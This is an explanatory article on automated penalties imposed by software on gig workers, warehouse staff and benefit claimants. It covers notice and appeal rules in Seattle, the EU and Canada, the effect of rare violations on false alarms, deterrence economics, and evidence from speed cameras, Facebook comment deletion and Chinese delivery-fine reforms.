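# Automated sanctions against people who deviate from algorithmic instructions

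## What an automated sanction is

An automated sanction is a penalty that software imposes or starts by default when it classifies a person as not complying with a rule, target or instruction. A delivery app may close a courier's account after too many late orders, or a welfare agency's computer may stop a payment because two records don't match. Employers and welfare offices punished people before they had computers, but automation allows a penalty to follow from a measurement before anyone has looked at the case.

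Most of the evidence comes from gig platforms, warehouses and public benefits. Gig workers get their work through an app, so the main penalty is deactivation, in which the platform removes a worker's access to the app temporarily or permanently. In warehouses, software tracks the pace of work and can start disciplinary steps. Amazon, for example, measures "time off task", the minutes when a worker is not registered as working. Benefits agencies use software to check claims, stop payments and demand money back. The Government of Canada's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* counts both deciding whether someone is eligible for benefits and starting an investigation into someone's conduct as administrative decisions, so a decision can come well before any penalty.

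Outside these settings the practice is less common but not rare. The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. Across the six countries, the adoption rate was 14% for tools that sanction poor performance and 23% for tools that reward good performance. The 14% includes software that only helps a manager discipline someone, so fully automated penalties are presumably rarer. Among managers whose firms use software to direct, monitor or evaluate staff, 28% said it was unclear who is responsible for a wrong decision, which was the most common complaint in the survey.

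The same issue now arises for AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and can act on accounts, messages or records. Someone has to decide whether an agent should have enforcement authority, which is the power to make a penalty take effect rather than only flag or recommend one.

### From instruction to repair

*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) divides automated policing into surveillance, analysis and action. With a red-light camera, a sensor photographs the car, a program looks up the plate and finds the registered owner, who may not have been driving, and a machine prints and posts the ticket. Penalties at work and in welfare offices pass through the same stages, but the person first receives an instruction, and after the penalty may get notice, a review, an appeal or some repair of the loss.

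In an invented example, Ana delivers meals by bicycle for an app. Couriers must deliver at least 90 of their last 100 orders by the time shown on the customer's screen, or the app blocks their accounts for seven days. Ana's record shows 88 on-time deliveries, so the app blocks her account.

The instruction itself may be the problem. A cyclist may be unable to meet delivery times that the app calculated from a car's route. If the company raised the target last week and told nobody, Ana broke a rule she had no chance to follow. Seattle's deactivation ordinance, in effect since January 2025, requires companies to publish a policy listing what can lead to deactivation, and the grounds must be reasonably related to safe and efficient operations. Uber and Instacart challenged the ordinance in court, but a panel of judges found its wording clear enough, according to *App-Based Worker Deactivation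 Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge*. Following an instruction can also be dangerous, for instance on an icy road. The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), a treaty from the United Nations' labour agency, would protect a platform worker who leaves a situation she reasonably believes is an imminent and serious danger. It binds only the countries that ratify it, and enters into force a year after the first two ratifications.

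The app then measures Ana's performance, logging each delivery when her phone reports that she has tapped a button. Two of the twelve orders logged as late went to basement flats without a signal. She arrived on time, but her phone reported the deliveries several minutes later. Her true score is therefore 90, which meets the target.

The program then classifies the result by comparing 88 with 90. Four other orders were late because restaurants handed over the food late, but the program has no field for causes. A dispatcher who knew about the queue in the kitchen might have excused those orders. Hartzog and colleagues argue that lawmakers wrote many laws assuming this kind of leniency, and that anyone who automates one stage of enforcement should deliberately keep human judgement, with its slowness, in another. A penalty is wrongful if the person complied, was entitled or had a valid reason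 to deviate, and Ana has a claim on two of those grounds.

The app then imposes the penalty by blocking her account from Friday evening, which costs her a week's income, say £500. Proportionality requires the severity of a penalty to match the seriousness of the breach. A week without pay for falling two orders short would look heavy even if the count had been right.

Notice means telling the person what they are accused of, on what evidence, and how to answer. Ana receives a message that her account "no longer meets our standards", so she cannot tell which orders to dispute. Under the rules in Washington State L&I's *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections*, which cover ride-hailing drivers, a company must state in writing the reason and the internal policy the driver violated. It must also say when the block begins and whether it is permanent. If it is not, the company must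 say when it should end and what the driver has to do about it. Seattle's ordinance, which covers other app-based workers, goes further on timing. Most workers must get 14 days' warning before a deactivation, along with the records the company relied on, according to Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights*.

The burden of proof determines who has to prove the case and how convincingly. In Seattle, the company must be able to show that a worker "more likely than not" violated its policy. Without such a rule, Ana would have to prove that the restaurants were slow, using timestamps that only the app's owner has.

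In an internal review, the body that imposed the penalty reconsiders it. Such a review typically misses errors in the measurements behind a figure. In Ana's case, a support worker opens her file, reads the figure of 88 and confirms the suspension without seeing the measurement error. The review can also come too late. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards gives companies 14 days to answer an appeal, and an answer on the last day would reach Ana after a seven-day suspension had ended. A worker who does not appeal to the company within 90 days of the notice also loses the right to complain to the city or to sue.

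An independent appeal goes to someone outside that body who can make a binding decision. Many workers have no such appeal, and an outside authority may lack the power to judge the reason for a sanction. Until 31 May 2027, Seattle's labour office can investigate whether a company supplied a notice of rights, a policy, evidence and a way to challenge the deactivation (City of Seattle, 2025). It cannot investigate whether the reason itself was permissible until 1 June 2027, The Seattle Medium reports. Before then, the office could investigate whether the company sent Ana her delivery records, but could not rule on whether delays by restaurants justify suspending her.

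Repair is the last link, and it involves more than reopening the account. Ana has lost £500, and her file still shows 88 and a suspension, so the next bad week could bring a harsher penalty. Fair Work Center's *Deactivation Resources* advises that a worker in Seattle is entitled to reinstatement and back pay if the company cannot justify the deactivation. The European Union's Platform Work Directive has a similar rule. According to Equinet (2024), a network of European equality bodies, a platform must correct a decision that infringes a worker's rights within two weeks of making it, and must pay adequate compensation if it cannot.

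### Refusal, shortfall, suspicion and mismatch

The single label "noncompliant" can cover four quite different events, and software may answer all of them with the same blocked account.

Ana might knowingly refuse an instruction, for example by declining the app's offer of a nine-kilometre trip in the rain for little money. Whether that is misconduct depends on whether she was free to say no. Seattle gives workers that freedom by prohibiting companies from deactivating them for rejecting any number or type of offers.

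Falling short of a metric is different, because Ana was trying to comply. Her on-time score depends on traffic, kitchens and the phone network as well as her own effort. Customer ratings have a similar problem because they also reflect the customer's mood. Seattle bars companies from deactivating workers solely because of their aggregate rating.

In cases of suspected fraud, the software infers misconduct that nobody has observed. Two courier accounts can log in from one phone because someone has rented out an account, or because Ana has lent her phone to her sister, who rides for the same app and whose own phone has broken.

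Records in two databases can differ without any misconduct. Ana's driving licence, for example, shows two surnames, while her account shows one. An employer may correctly report wages to a benefits office for the month it paid them, while the claimant correctly reports them for the month she earned them.

So a person whom software penalises for suspected fraud or for a mismatch may not have deviated from any instruction. Yet the law tends to give people less protection when the allegation is fraud. Seattle lists fraud as "egregious misconduct", for which a company may skip both the prior investigation and the 14 days' notice. Washington State L&I excludes from its appeals process any deactivation related to an allegation of wilful or knowing fraud, so the accusation alone prevents an appeal. These exemptions have a reason, at least for notice, because a real fraudster could keep taking money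 during the notice period. But they depend on what the company alleges, so an innocent courier accused of fraud for sharing a phone loses the protections too.

### How much the software decides

Software can have four levels of involvement in a penalty. It can only flag a worker for a manager to investigate. It can recommend a penalty, such as a seven-day suspension, that takes effect if the manager approves. It can set a penalty that takes effect unless a person cancels it, such as an account closure scheduled for midnight. Or it can close the account with no person involved. Only the last two are automated sanctions in the strict sense, because in those cases the software has the authority to enforce the penalty.

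These degrees are a shortened form of the ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978, which Shneiderman (2020) reprints in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, at level 5 it acts if the human approves, at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto, and at level 7 the computer acts and then informs the human. At level 10 it ignores the human. Shneiderman objects that the scale implies every gain in automation reduces human control, and argues that a good design can have plenty of both. His objection also applies to penalties. An app could suspend couriers automatically and still let Ana freeze her suspension by disputing it. A system in which a manager approves 300 recommendations in a shift is lower on the scale, but gives the manager very little control.

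That manager is hard to place in any classification by degrees of automation. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) cites earlier work on people who "rubber stamp" a prepared decision because they lack the time, context or skills to judge the individual case. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, has the same effect. This report therefore uses "human review" to mean any examination by a person before or after a penalty takes effect, whatever power that person actually has to change it. Some official categories are just as broad. In the *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a "human-on-the-loop" system normally runs by itself under human supervision. The guideline places a fraud detector in this category as long as people can override its decisions afterwards, regardless of how often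 they do.

Lawmakers draw the line between automated and human decisions in different places. The European Union defines automated decision-making systems on platforms as those that "take or support" significant decisions, including the suspension of an account, so the definition covers systems that only make recommendations. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys other laws, which restrict only "solely" automated decisions or give people a right to human intervention afterwards. According to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026), the ILO's treaty calls for a written explanation and a review, on request, with "appropriate human involvement". Each country will have to decide what kind of involvement is appropriate.

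### Which penalties anyone can undo

A wrongful penalty does less harm if someone can reverse it completely. The table lists penalties roughly from easiest to hardest to undo.

| Penalty | What undoing it takes | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Deleting the entry | Later penalties that counted the warning |
| Lost pay | Paying the missing amount | Bills that fell due in the meantime |
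| Fine | Refunding it | The time and cost of contesting it |
| Suspension | Restoring access and paying for the lost days | Earnings that nobody can work out exactly |
| Debt | Cancelling it and returning what the agency collected | Years of repayments, borrowing to meet them |
| Dismissal or permanent deactivation | Reinstatement with back pay | Months without work, a vehicle already sold |

The order of severity depends on the worker's circumstances. A family without savings can lose its home after losing a week's pay, while a worker with three other apps on her phone may hardly notice a deactivation. Severity also depends on how long a sanction lasts, and rules based on length leave gaps. In Washington State, a ride-hailing driver can appeal an account block only once it has lasted three consecutive days, so a company could block a driver every Saturday and Sunday of the month without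 the driver being able to appeal.

Canada's federal government has tried to account for reversibility in its rules for its own departments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in a version since amended, sorts automated decisions into four levels, from those whose effects are "reversible and brief" to those whose effects are "irreversible and perpetual". Software may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a human must make the final decision at the two upper ones.

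Departments determine a system's level by filling in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire that still asks about the duration and reversibility of a decision. Its 65 risk questions carry at most 169 points, of which 52 come from the 20 questions about impact, including reversibility. A system that scored all 52 impact points and no others would score 31%, which puts it at Level II, the second lowest. In practice other questions would add points, but on this arithmetic the severity of a penalty cannot by itself put a system in the upper half of the scale.

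### Counting wrongful penalties

Precision is the share of penalties that fall on people who did break the rule. It is easy to confuse with the reversal rate, which is the share of penalties overturned. A reversal rate means little unless readers know whether it is a share of all penalties or only of those appealed. If Ana's app suspends 1,000 couriers in a year, 100 of them appeal, and 60 win, the reversal rate is 60% of appeals but 6% of all penalties. A company could quote the lower figure and a union the higher one.

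Neither figure gives the precision. The 900 couriers who never appealed may have been guilty, or they may have found other work, missed the deadline or failed to understand the message. Reviewers also uphold some wrongful suspensions and overturn some correct ones. Measuring precision would require checking a random sample of all 1,000 suspensions against what happened on the road. Precision could be low even for a detector that is usually right, because when violations are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct detections.

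## What theory predicts about automated penalties

### Rare violations and false alarms

Suppose a benefits agency runs a fraud check on 100,000 people, of whom 1%, or 1,000, have broken the rules. The software catches 90% of the violators, resulting in 900 correct penalties. It also flags 2% of the 99,000 people who complied, resulting in 1,980 wrongful penalties. The software has classified 97,920 of the 100,000 people correctly, so its owner could truthfully advertise it as 98% accurate, but only 900 of the 2,880 penalties are correct, a precision of 31%.

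If 10% of people broke the rules instead of 1%, the same software would penalise 9,000 violators and 1,800 compliers, and its precision would be 83%. At 1%, it would reach 90% precision only if it penalised about 0.1% of compliers instead of 2%. Software that has high precision among people whom investigators already suspect can therefore have much lower precision when an agency runs it on everybody.

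A second check can help a great deal, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In all three versions in the table, a penalty takes effect only if the second check confirms it.

| Second check | Correct penalties | Wrongful penalties | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
| Same error rates, independent evidence | 810 | 40 | 95% |
| Same error rates, but half the false alarms come from a bad record that both checks use | 810 | 1,010 | 45% |
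| A reviewer who approves 95% of all flags | 855 | 1,881 | 31% |

The independent check removes 98% of the wrongful penalties but also lets 90 more violators go unpenalized. A human reviewer who signs off on nearly every penalty does not change the share of penalties that are correct.

### When a penalty deters

Wrongful penalties might be worth accepting if they deterred other people from breaking the rules. The economic theory of law enforcement provides a way to test this idea. In *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968), a person breaks a rule if they expect more benefit from doing so than from the alternatives, taking into account both the chance and the size of the punishment.

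Let c be what it costs a person to comply, and S the size of the penalty. Let q1 be the chance of a penalty for someone who deviates, and q0 the chance for someone who complies. Deviating then costs q1 × S on average, while complying costs c + q0 × S. The person complies if the second sum is no larger than the first, which gives the deterrence condition:

c ≤ (q1 − q0) × S

With the software above and a penalty of £500, the right-hand side is (0.90 − 0.02) × £500, or £440. Anyone who can comply for less than that will do so. If the software gets worse at catching violators and q1 falls to 0.80, the figure drops to £390. It also drops to £390 if the software still catches 90% of violators but flags 12% of compliers. Wrongful penalties weaken deterrence because they reduce the reward for complying. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) traces this equivalence to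 a 1986 paper by Png and lists Polinsky and Shavell among the later economists who adopted it.

Missed violations and false alarms can affect deterrence equally but cause different amounts of harm. In the example, raising the rate of missed violations by ten percentage points lets 100 more violators go, while raising the false alarm rate by the same amount penalises 9,900 more people who did nothing wrong.

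Rizzolli and Stanca also show that the equivalence holds only for people who are indifferent to risk. A wrongful £500 penalty takes half the savings of a worker who has £1,000. If she had gained £200 by breaking the rule, the same penalty would take about 42% of her £1,200. A loss hurts most people more when they have less, so the wrongful penalty hurts her more than the deserved one would have. Wrongful penalties therefore weaken deterrence more than missed ones do. In their laboratory experiments, where participants could steal from one another, wrongful penalties did have the stronger effect.

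Lando argues in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?* (2004) that some wrongful penalties don't change incentives. A speed camera can misjudge a driver's speed, or it can misread another car's number plate and send her the fine. The risk of a misread plate is the same whether or not she speeds, so it doesn't affect her incentive to obey the limit. Many database mismatches work the same way. Delivering faster would not protect Ana, the courier from the earlier example, from a block caused by her two surnames.

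The cancelling works for fines because a driver can be fined twice. It works less well for permanent deactivation because a company can close an account only once. If Ana has a 5% chance of losing her account whatever she does, then 5% of the time misconduct adds no further penalty.

Lando also questions the assumption that people can only comply or deviate. A driver can pick any speed, and one who fears an inaccurate camera may drive well below the limit to avoid a mistaken penalty. Moderate errors can therefore cause too much compliance. A courier with a delivery target would leave a similar margin by riding faster than the target requires. She has a reason to stop trying only when the measurements become so noisy that her behaviour hardly affects them.

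The deterrence condition also depends on what people believe. A courier who receives a vague notice cannot tell whether the software caught a real breach or made a mistake. She may therefore see little difference between q1 and q0, the chances of a penalty with and without a breach, even if the difference is large. Penalties also cannot deter someone who is unable to comply, such as a cyclist whose delivery times the app calculated for a car.

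### Whether a larger penalty makes up for errors

In theory, an operator can offset a rise in false alarms by raising S. When false alarms rise to 12%, a penalty of £564 restores the deterrent to £440. But the example now has 11,880 wrongly penalised people instead of 1,980, and together they lose about £6.7 million instead of £990,000. If q0 reaches q1, no penalty, however large, deters anyone.

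Honest people can also leave, because a complier's expected loss, q0 × S, rises from £10 to about £68 in this example. Rizzolli and Stanca cite Kaplow and Shavell's point that errors discourage people from taking part in useful activities. A careful courier with another job offer may quit, while one who planned to cheat has less reason to leave. An operator may also be unable to raise S, because permanent deactivation is usually the harshest penalty a platform can impose on a worker.

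The reply is stronger when errors are already rare. With the independent second check, the deterrent falls from £440 to about £405 because fewer violators receive a penalty. Raising S to about £544 restores it, and only 40 innocent people pay the higher amount. It is therefore better to improve accuracy before raising the penalty. In Rasmusen's (1995) model of courts, a bigger punishment similarly makes a false conviction more harmful and care in avoiding one more valuable. Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe the chance of punishment influences offenders more than its size does. If they are right, raising S is also a weak substitute for better detection.

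### Measured and unmeasured work

Even a perfectly accurate penalty can do harm if it covers only part of a job. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) study workers who divide their attention among several tasks. Their main example is paying teachers based on pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In 1989 a South Carolina teacher went further and gave her pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her rating.

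The mechanism is clearest in their model of a building contractor. A homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time but not whether he works carefully. He is willing to do some work for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how he divides it between speed and care, so she can ask for both. Once she adds a bonus for speed, every hour he spends on care loses him bonus money, and he moves all his effort to speed. If a job done without care is worthless, the best contract has no bonus for speed, even when lateness is easy to measure.

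Penalties, like bonuses, make the measured task worth more to the worker than the unmeasured one. An app that blocks couriers for late deliveries but doesn't measure careful riding gives them a reason to take risks at junctions. Warehouse workers who face penalties for working slowly may neglect safe lifting.

The result depends on tasks competing for the same effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that stronger incentives on the measured task become more attractive when doing one task makes the other easier. For example, keeping a workstation tidy might make a packer both faster and safer. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, but a courier cannot delegate careful riding to someone else.

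### Instructions that are costly to reject

Workers often have information that is missing from the software's data. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model what happens to that information when deviating from a recommendation makes the worker worse off.

In one example, a judge decides whether to jail or release a defendant after seeing a computer's recommendation. If jailing a harmless person and releasing a dangerous one are equally bad, the judge should release anyone whose chance of reoffending is at most 50%. Now suppose the judge also faces a penalty, such as an audit or a critical newspaper story, but only after releasing someone against the computer's advice who then reoffends. If that penalty is twice as bad as the original harm, then when the computer recommends jail, the judge will release only people whose chance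 of reoffending is at most 25%.

The limit falls from cI/(cI + cII) to cI/(cI + cII + Δ), where cI is the loss from wrongly jailing someone, cII is the loss from wrongly releasing someone, and Δ is the added personal loss. With values of 1, 1 and 2, the limit falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that increasing the personal penalty for deviating from a recommendation never reduces obedience and never improves the outcome. In some settings, giving any recommendation leads to worse outcomes than giving none. For example, a judge might question a defendant and, after taking the algorithm's recommendation into account, estimate the risk at 40%. The judge would have released him, but jails him because of the penalty, discarding useful evidence from the questioning.

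The distortion is largest in uncertain cases. A judge who is sure of the right answer can still deviate, because the extra penalty applies only after a mistake. Many automated sanctions are harsher because they penalise a deviation even when it turns out well. Even if Ana is certain that the bridge on her route is icy, she may cross it if the detour would cost her a week's income.

The model assumes that the judge and the designer want the same outcomes. But if workers would otherwise cut corners, penalizing deviations could improve their decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess propose that the algorithm give no recommendation when it is unsure. Similarly, a sanction system could drop the penalty for deviating from low-confidence instructions.

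Reviewers face the same kind of risk. A manager who reinstates a courier against the software's advice will have to explain herself if he later steals an order, but if she upholds a wrongful suspension, she may never hear about it again. She could therefore agree with the software even when she thinks it is wrong, so training that eliminated automation bias would not remove the incentive.

### Who pays for a mistake

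An operator has to decide how likely a violation must be before the software imposes a penalty. If W is the loss from a wrongful penalty and M is the loss from a missed violation, penalising is worthwhile only when the probability of a violation exceeds W/(W + M).

Suppose a missed fraud costs a platform £100, and a wrongful suspension costs the worker £500 in lost income and the platform £20 in support time and recruitment. If everyone's costs count, the software should suspend only people who are at least 84% likely to be guilty (520/620). The threshold falls to 17% (20/120) if only the platform's costs count. The flagged person in the base-rate example was 31% likely to be guilty, so the platform would suspend her unless it had to compensate wrongly suspended workers for their lost income.

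Back pay moves the cost to the operator if workers receive it. If only one in ten wrongly suspended workers recovers the £500, the platform's expected cost per mistake is £70 and its threshold rises only to 41%. In *State Liability for Wrongful Conviction*, Fon and Schäfer (2007) find that compensating wrongly convicted people can also reduce crime, because it makes honesty more rewarding. But they warn that liability may distort judges' behaviour. An internal reviewer whose employer pays for every reversal has a similar reason to uphold a bad decision.

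Seattle's "more likely than not" standard of proof sets the threshold at 50%, so a flag with a 31% chance of being right would not be enough without further evidence. *Deterrence vs Judicial Error* presents a model in which rules resembling the common law, which uses this kind of standard, suit a legal system focused mainly on incentives. Giving more weight to avoiding errors leads to a higher standard. That would favour requiring stronger proof than "more likely than not" before someone loses her livelihood.

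### Technological due process

Thresholds and incentives determine how many mistakes a system makes, but people also need a way to correct those mistakes. Citron's *Technological Due Process*, a 2008 article about American public agencies, gives the main legal account of why correcting them is difficult. Due process is the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure when the government takes away someone's liberty or property. It requires at least notice and a chance to be heard.

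Citron argues that automation weakens both notice and hearings. Some systems stopped benefits without warning, and others sent notices that barely explained why. People who don't know the case against them are less likely to request a hearing, and those who do get one can't prepare. The hearing officer may then presume that the computer is right, and courts don't disqualify officers for that as they do for personal ties to a party.

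Programmers can also change a rule while turning it into code. Colorado's benefits system included a question for caseworkers about whether a food stamp applicant was a "beggar", although no federal or state policy called for it. An error in the code affects everyone the code is applied to, so wrongful penalties should come in large batches with the same cause.

American courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case, to decide how much procedure a person deserves. They weigh the person's interest and the likely gain in accuracy against the government's interests, including cost. If an expert charges $20,000 to find a fault in the code that cost one claimant $3,000, a court looking only at that case would probably refuse to pay. But if the same fault would affect 1,000 future claimants, the correction is worth $3 million, and repeating it in each case costs almost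 nothing. Citron concludes that the test should count those future cases.

She also observes that agencies investigate errors unevenly. Officials will study how the "No Fly" software missed a terrorist who boarded a plane, but if it stops a four-year-old, they probably won't ask why it flags too many people. Correcting only the misses would lead a system to produce more false alarms over time.

Her remedies include recording how the software reached each decision, testing it on invented cases before launch, and requiring hearing officers to explain any reliance on it. The constitutional guarantee binds governments, not private platforms, but Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, argue that the same tradition should guide safeguards for people whom automated scoring systems misclassify.

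If Citron is right, specific notices should lead to more appeals and help wrongly penalised people win them. The reversal rate among appeals could still fall, because better notices might also lead more people with weak cases to appeal. The number of wrongful penalties corrected is therefore a better test than the reversal rate.

### Procedural justice

Citron values fair procedure mainly because it prevents errors. The psychologist Tom Tyler thinks it also affects whether people obey. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), which drew on interviews with Chicago residents, he argued that people follow rules largely because they see the authority as legitimate. That judgement depends on whether they could tell their side and whether the decision-maker seemed neutral, respectful and sincere. People can accept a bad outcome if the process was fair.

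Under the deterrence condition, an explanation matters only if it changes what someone believes about q1, q0 or S. Tyler's account instead predicts that if two couriers face the same penalty with the same probability, but one gets a hearing and the other gets an automated message, the second will afterwards be less willing to follow rules that nobody is monitoring.

Interviews cannot easily show whether perceived fairness leads people to obey, since people who already respect an authority may both obey it and describe it as fair. The theory may also fit courts and police better than delivery apps, which workers may never have regarded as legitimate authorities. A polite hearing can make people accept a penalty that is wrong, so satisfaction with an appeal is poor evidence that it corrects errors.

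### Predictions to test

- When violations are rare, most penalties from a single automated check will be wrongful unless its false-alarm rate is lower than the violation rate.
- Wrongful penalties that people could have avoided by deviating will weaken compliance, while penalties that strike regardless of behaviour will have little effect on it.
- Penalties tied to one measure will improve that measure and worsen work that nobody measures, including safety.
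- Workers and reviewers will follow the software against their own evidence, most often in uncertain cases.
- Operators that must compensate people for wrongful penalties will impose fewer of them.
- Specific notice and independent appeals will correct more errors than vague notice and internal review.
- With the penalty and its probability held constant, a fair hearing will increase later compliance if Tyler is right, and make no difference if only deterrence matters.

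## Experiments on monitoring, penalties and discretion

### Speed cameras and deleted comments

The strongest evidence that automated penalties can change behaviour comes from roads. *Speed cameras*, a guide from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, summarises a systematic review of 51 studies. Cameras reduced collisions by 19%, injury collisions by 18%, and severe or fatal collisions by 21%. The reviewers did not check for publication bias, so the true effects may be smaller if researchers tended not to publish disappointing results.

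In New York, drivers got far fewer tickets from a new camera once they had started to slow down. Over the first seven months, collisions fell by 30% and injuries by 16%, according to a report quoted in Streetsblog NYC's *Thursday's Headlines*. The report concluded that "effective deterrence does not require harsh penalties", which matches a belief that Becker attributed to people with judicial experience. But the New York figures could exaggerate the effect. If a city puts cameras where crashes have recently been unusually frequent, some of the decline would have happened anyway, because unusually high crash rates tend to return to normal.

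Speed cameras also enforce an unusually simple rule. A driver knows the limit, can read her speed on the dashboard and can always comply by slowing down. Her chance of a ticket depends almost entirely on what she does, unlike Ana's on-time score. The camera studies therefore show what automated penalties can do when the measurement is good and people are able to comply.

Automated penalties also changed behaviour on Facebook. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied 412 million public comments that 1.3 million adult American users posted between June and August 2022. A classifier scored how likely each comment was to break the rules on violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hid the comment from readers unless they changed a setting to see everything. Above a higher threshold, it deleted the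 comment and warned the author. It also blocked repeat offenders from posting for 24 hours.

A comment that scores just below Facebook's deletion threshold is very similar to one that scores just above it, so comparing what the two commenters do next is close to a randomised experiment, even though Facebook did not choose comments at random. Researchers call this method regression discontinuity. The score did not fully determine deletion, because user reports and other systems could also cause or prevent it. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the jump in later behaviour at the threshold by the jump in the probability of deletion. For example, if crossing the threshold made deletion 50 percentage points more likely and reduced later violations by 0.06 per person, the estimated effect of one deletion would be 0.12 fewer violations.

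The table gives the estimated effect of deleting content on its author. The count for repeat offenders leaves out the day they couldn't post.

| Author's record | Period | Change in comments hidden or deleted | Change in comments and posts made |
|---|---|---|---|
| First offence | 7 days | −0.12 | −4.6 |
| First offence | 28 days | −0.19 | −2.0 (not significant) |
| Repeat offence | 7 days | −0.11 | −3.4 (not significant) |
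| Repeat offence | 28 days | −0.28 | −9.8 (not significant) |

First offenders just below the threshold had an average of 0.23 comments hidden or deleted in the following week, so deletion halved their later violations. It also reduced their posting by about a third, and some of the first week's drop in violations came from people writing less. After four weeks, the drop in violations persisted, although most of the drop in posting had disappeared.

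The 24-hour suspension had no obvious extra effect. In the first week, repeat offenders improved about as much as first offenders, who received only a warning. But the two groups contain different people, so this is not a clean test of whether a larger penalty deters more.

Deletion also changed how other people behaved. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, it prevented about 0.9 later violations, and the effect was almost as large when the original author was excluded. Other users may have broken fewer rules because they had one less provocative comment to respond to. Deterrence probably doesn't explain the effect, because they had no way of knowing that Facebook had deleted anything.

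Hiding comments had no detectable effect on anyone. This fits the idea that a penalty deters people only if they know about it, since only deletion came with a warning. But the hidden comments also had lower scores than the deleted ones, and hiding might work better on worse comments.

The study has two gaps that matter for automated sanctions. It counts violations using Facebook's own moderation, so a user who learned to phrase threats in ways the classifier missed would appear to have reformed. It also does not measure how many of the deleted comments broke the rules. The classifier was least confident about the deleted comments just above the threshold, so some were probably removed wrongly, and the people who wrote them may have reacted differently from the rest. Losing a comment is also a much milder penalty than losing a week's pay.

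### Explaining a penalty

The warning on Facebook raises the question of how much notifying people contributes to a penalty's effect. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues cite earlier research that found people on Reddit, a discussion site, broke fewer rules after being told why content was removed. Both deterrence and Tyler's account of fair procedure could explain this.

A platform could test whether couriers respond only to deterrence or also to fair treatment by randomising its suspension notices. Suppose it suspends 2,000 couriers for late deliveries and tells them all which rule they broke, but gives a random half the delivery records and a chance to respond as well. If only deterrence matters, this second group should improve only on measured lateness. If Tyler is right that fair treatment encourages compliance, the group should also follow rules that nobody monitors, such as keeping hot and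 cold food apart. The trial could also test appeals by counting how many wrongful suspensions were corrected in each group.

### Late-delivery fines in China

Chinese delivery platforms have tried withdrawing fines for late deliveries. These fines amounted to 7% to 15% of riders' monthly income, according to an industry white paper cited by iChongqing. For a rider earning 8,000 yuan a month, that is 560 to 1,200 yuan.

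Meituan, a large delivery platform, began replacing the fines with a points system in the city of Quanzhou in December 2024. 陆 and 陈 (2026) report in *抽成降了、超时免罚了、判责有人管了* that both Meituan and its rival Taobao Flash Sale had abolished the fines by November 2026. The change was part of a round of negotiations in which China's national trade union federation reached agreements with 18 platforms.

Riders did not become much slower. In some of the pilot cities, the rate of late orders rose by about 0.8% and the rate of complaints fell by 12%, according to 中国宁波网's *算法治理落地！美团、淘宝闪购全面取消超时扣款* (2026). The article gives no source or period for these figures, and it does not specify whether the 0.8% is a relative rise or a rise in percentage points. If 5% of orders had been late before, the new rate would be 5.04% on the first reading and 5.8% on the second, a relative rise of 16%.

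Even if the rise was small, it could have several explanations. Riders may have had little control over lateness, in which case fines could never have done much to prevent it. The platforms also changed the work. Li Xincang, who leads a team of more than 110 Meituan riders in Beijing, says in *Delivery platform reforms prioritize riders' safety over speed* (Ji, 2026) that riders used to carry up to 12 orders at once, but that the system now limits them to six or seven and sets more reasonable delivery times.

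The third possibility is that the points have the same effect as the fines. A Meituan rider whose score falls too low because of repeated lateness has to take training or temporarily stop receiving orders. 陆 and 陈 explain that freelance riders at Taobao Flash Sale start with 70 points, lose up to two for a late order and earn a bonus above 75. A rider with 76 points could therefore lose the bonus by being late once. Zhao Xuena, a Meituan rider, told China Daily that a lower score would also reduce her wages, because the system doesn't prioritize riders with low scores when it assigns orders.

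So the platforms replaced the penalty instead of removing it. The new penalty is probably milder for most riders, since a single late order no longer costs them money directly, but it could be worse for those who are often late, because a suspension stops all their income.

Complaints may have fallen because riders took more care over handling food or being polite, which would fit Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory. But there was no comparison group, so the fall could equally have come from the smaller loads.

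### Paying riders for the time they wait at red lights

Huang Lixiang, a rider who is usually on time, told 中国宁波网 that the end of the fines made little direct difference to him. He would have preferred five or ten more minutes per delivery. His answer suggests that the deadline may matter more than the penalty for missing it. In the summer of 2026, Suzhou ran a pilot that changed the deadline.

Meituan's app had always allowed for the average time riders spend at red lights. Riders could therefore gain time by running a light, and could be late if they obeyed the law and met several long ones. On 31 July, Meituan and the traffic police began using live signal data from 1,100 junctions to add the time each rider actually waits to the deadline of every order she is carrying. One rider waited 2 minutes and 9 seconds during her first delivery, and by the end of the second the app had given her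 4 extra minutes.

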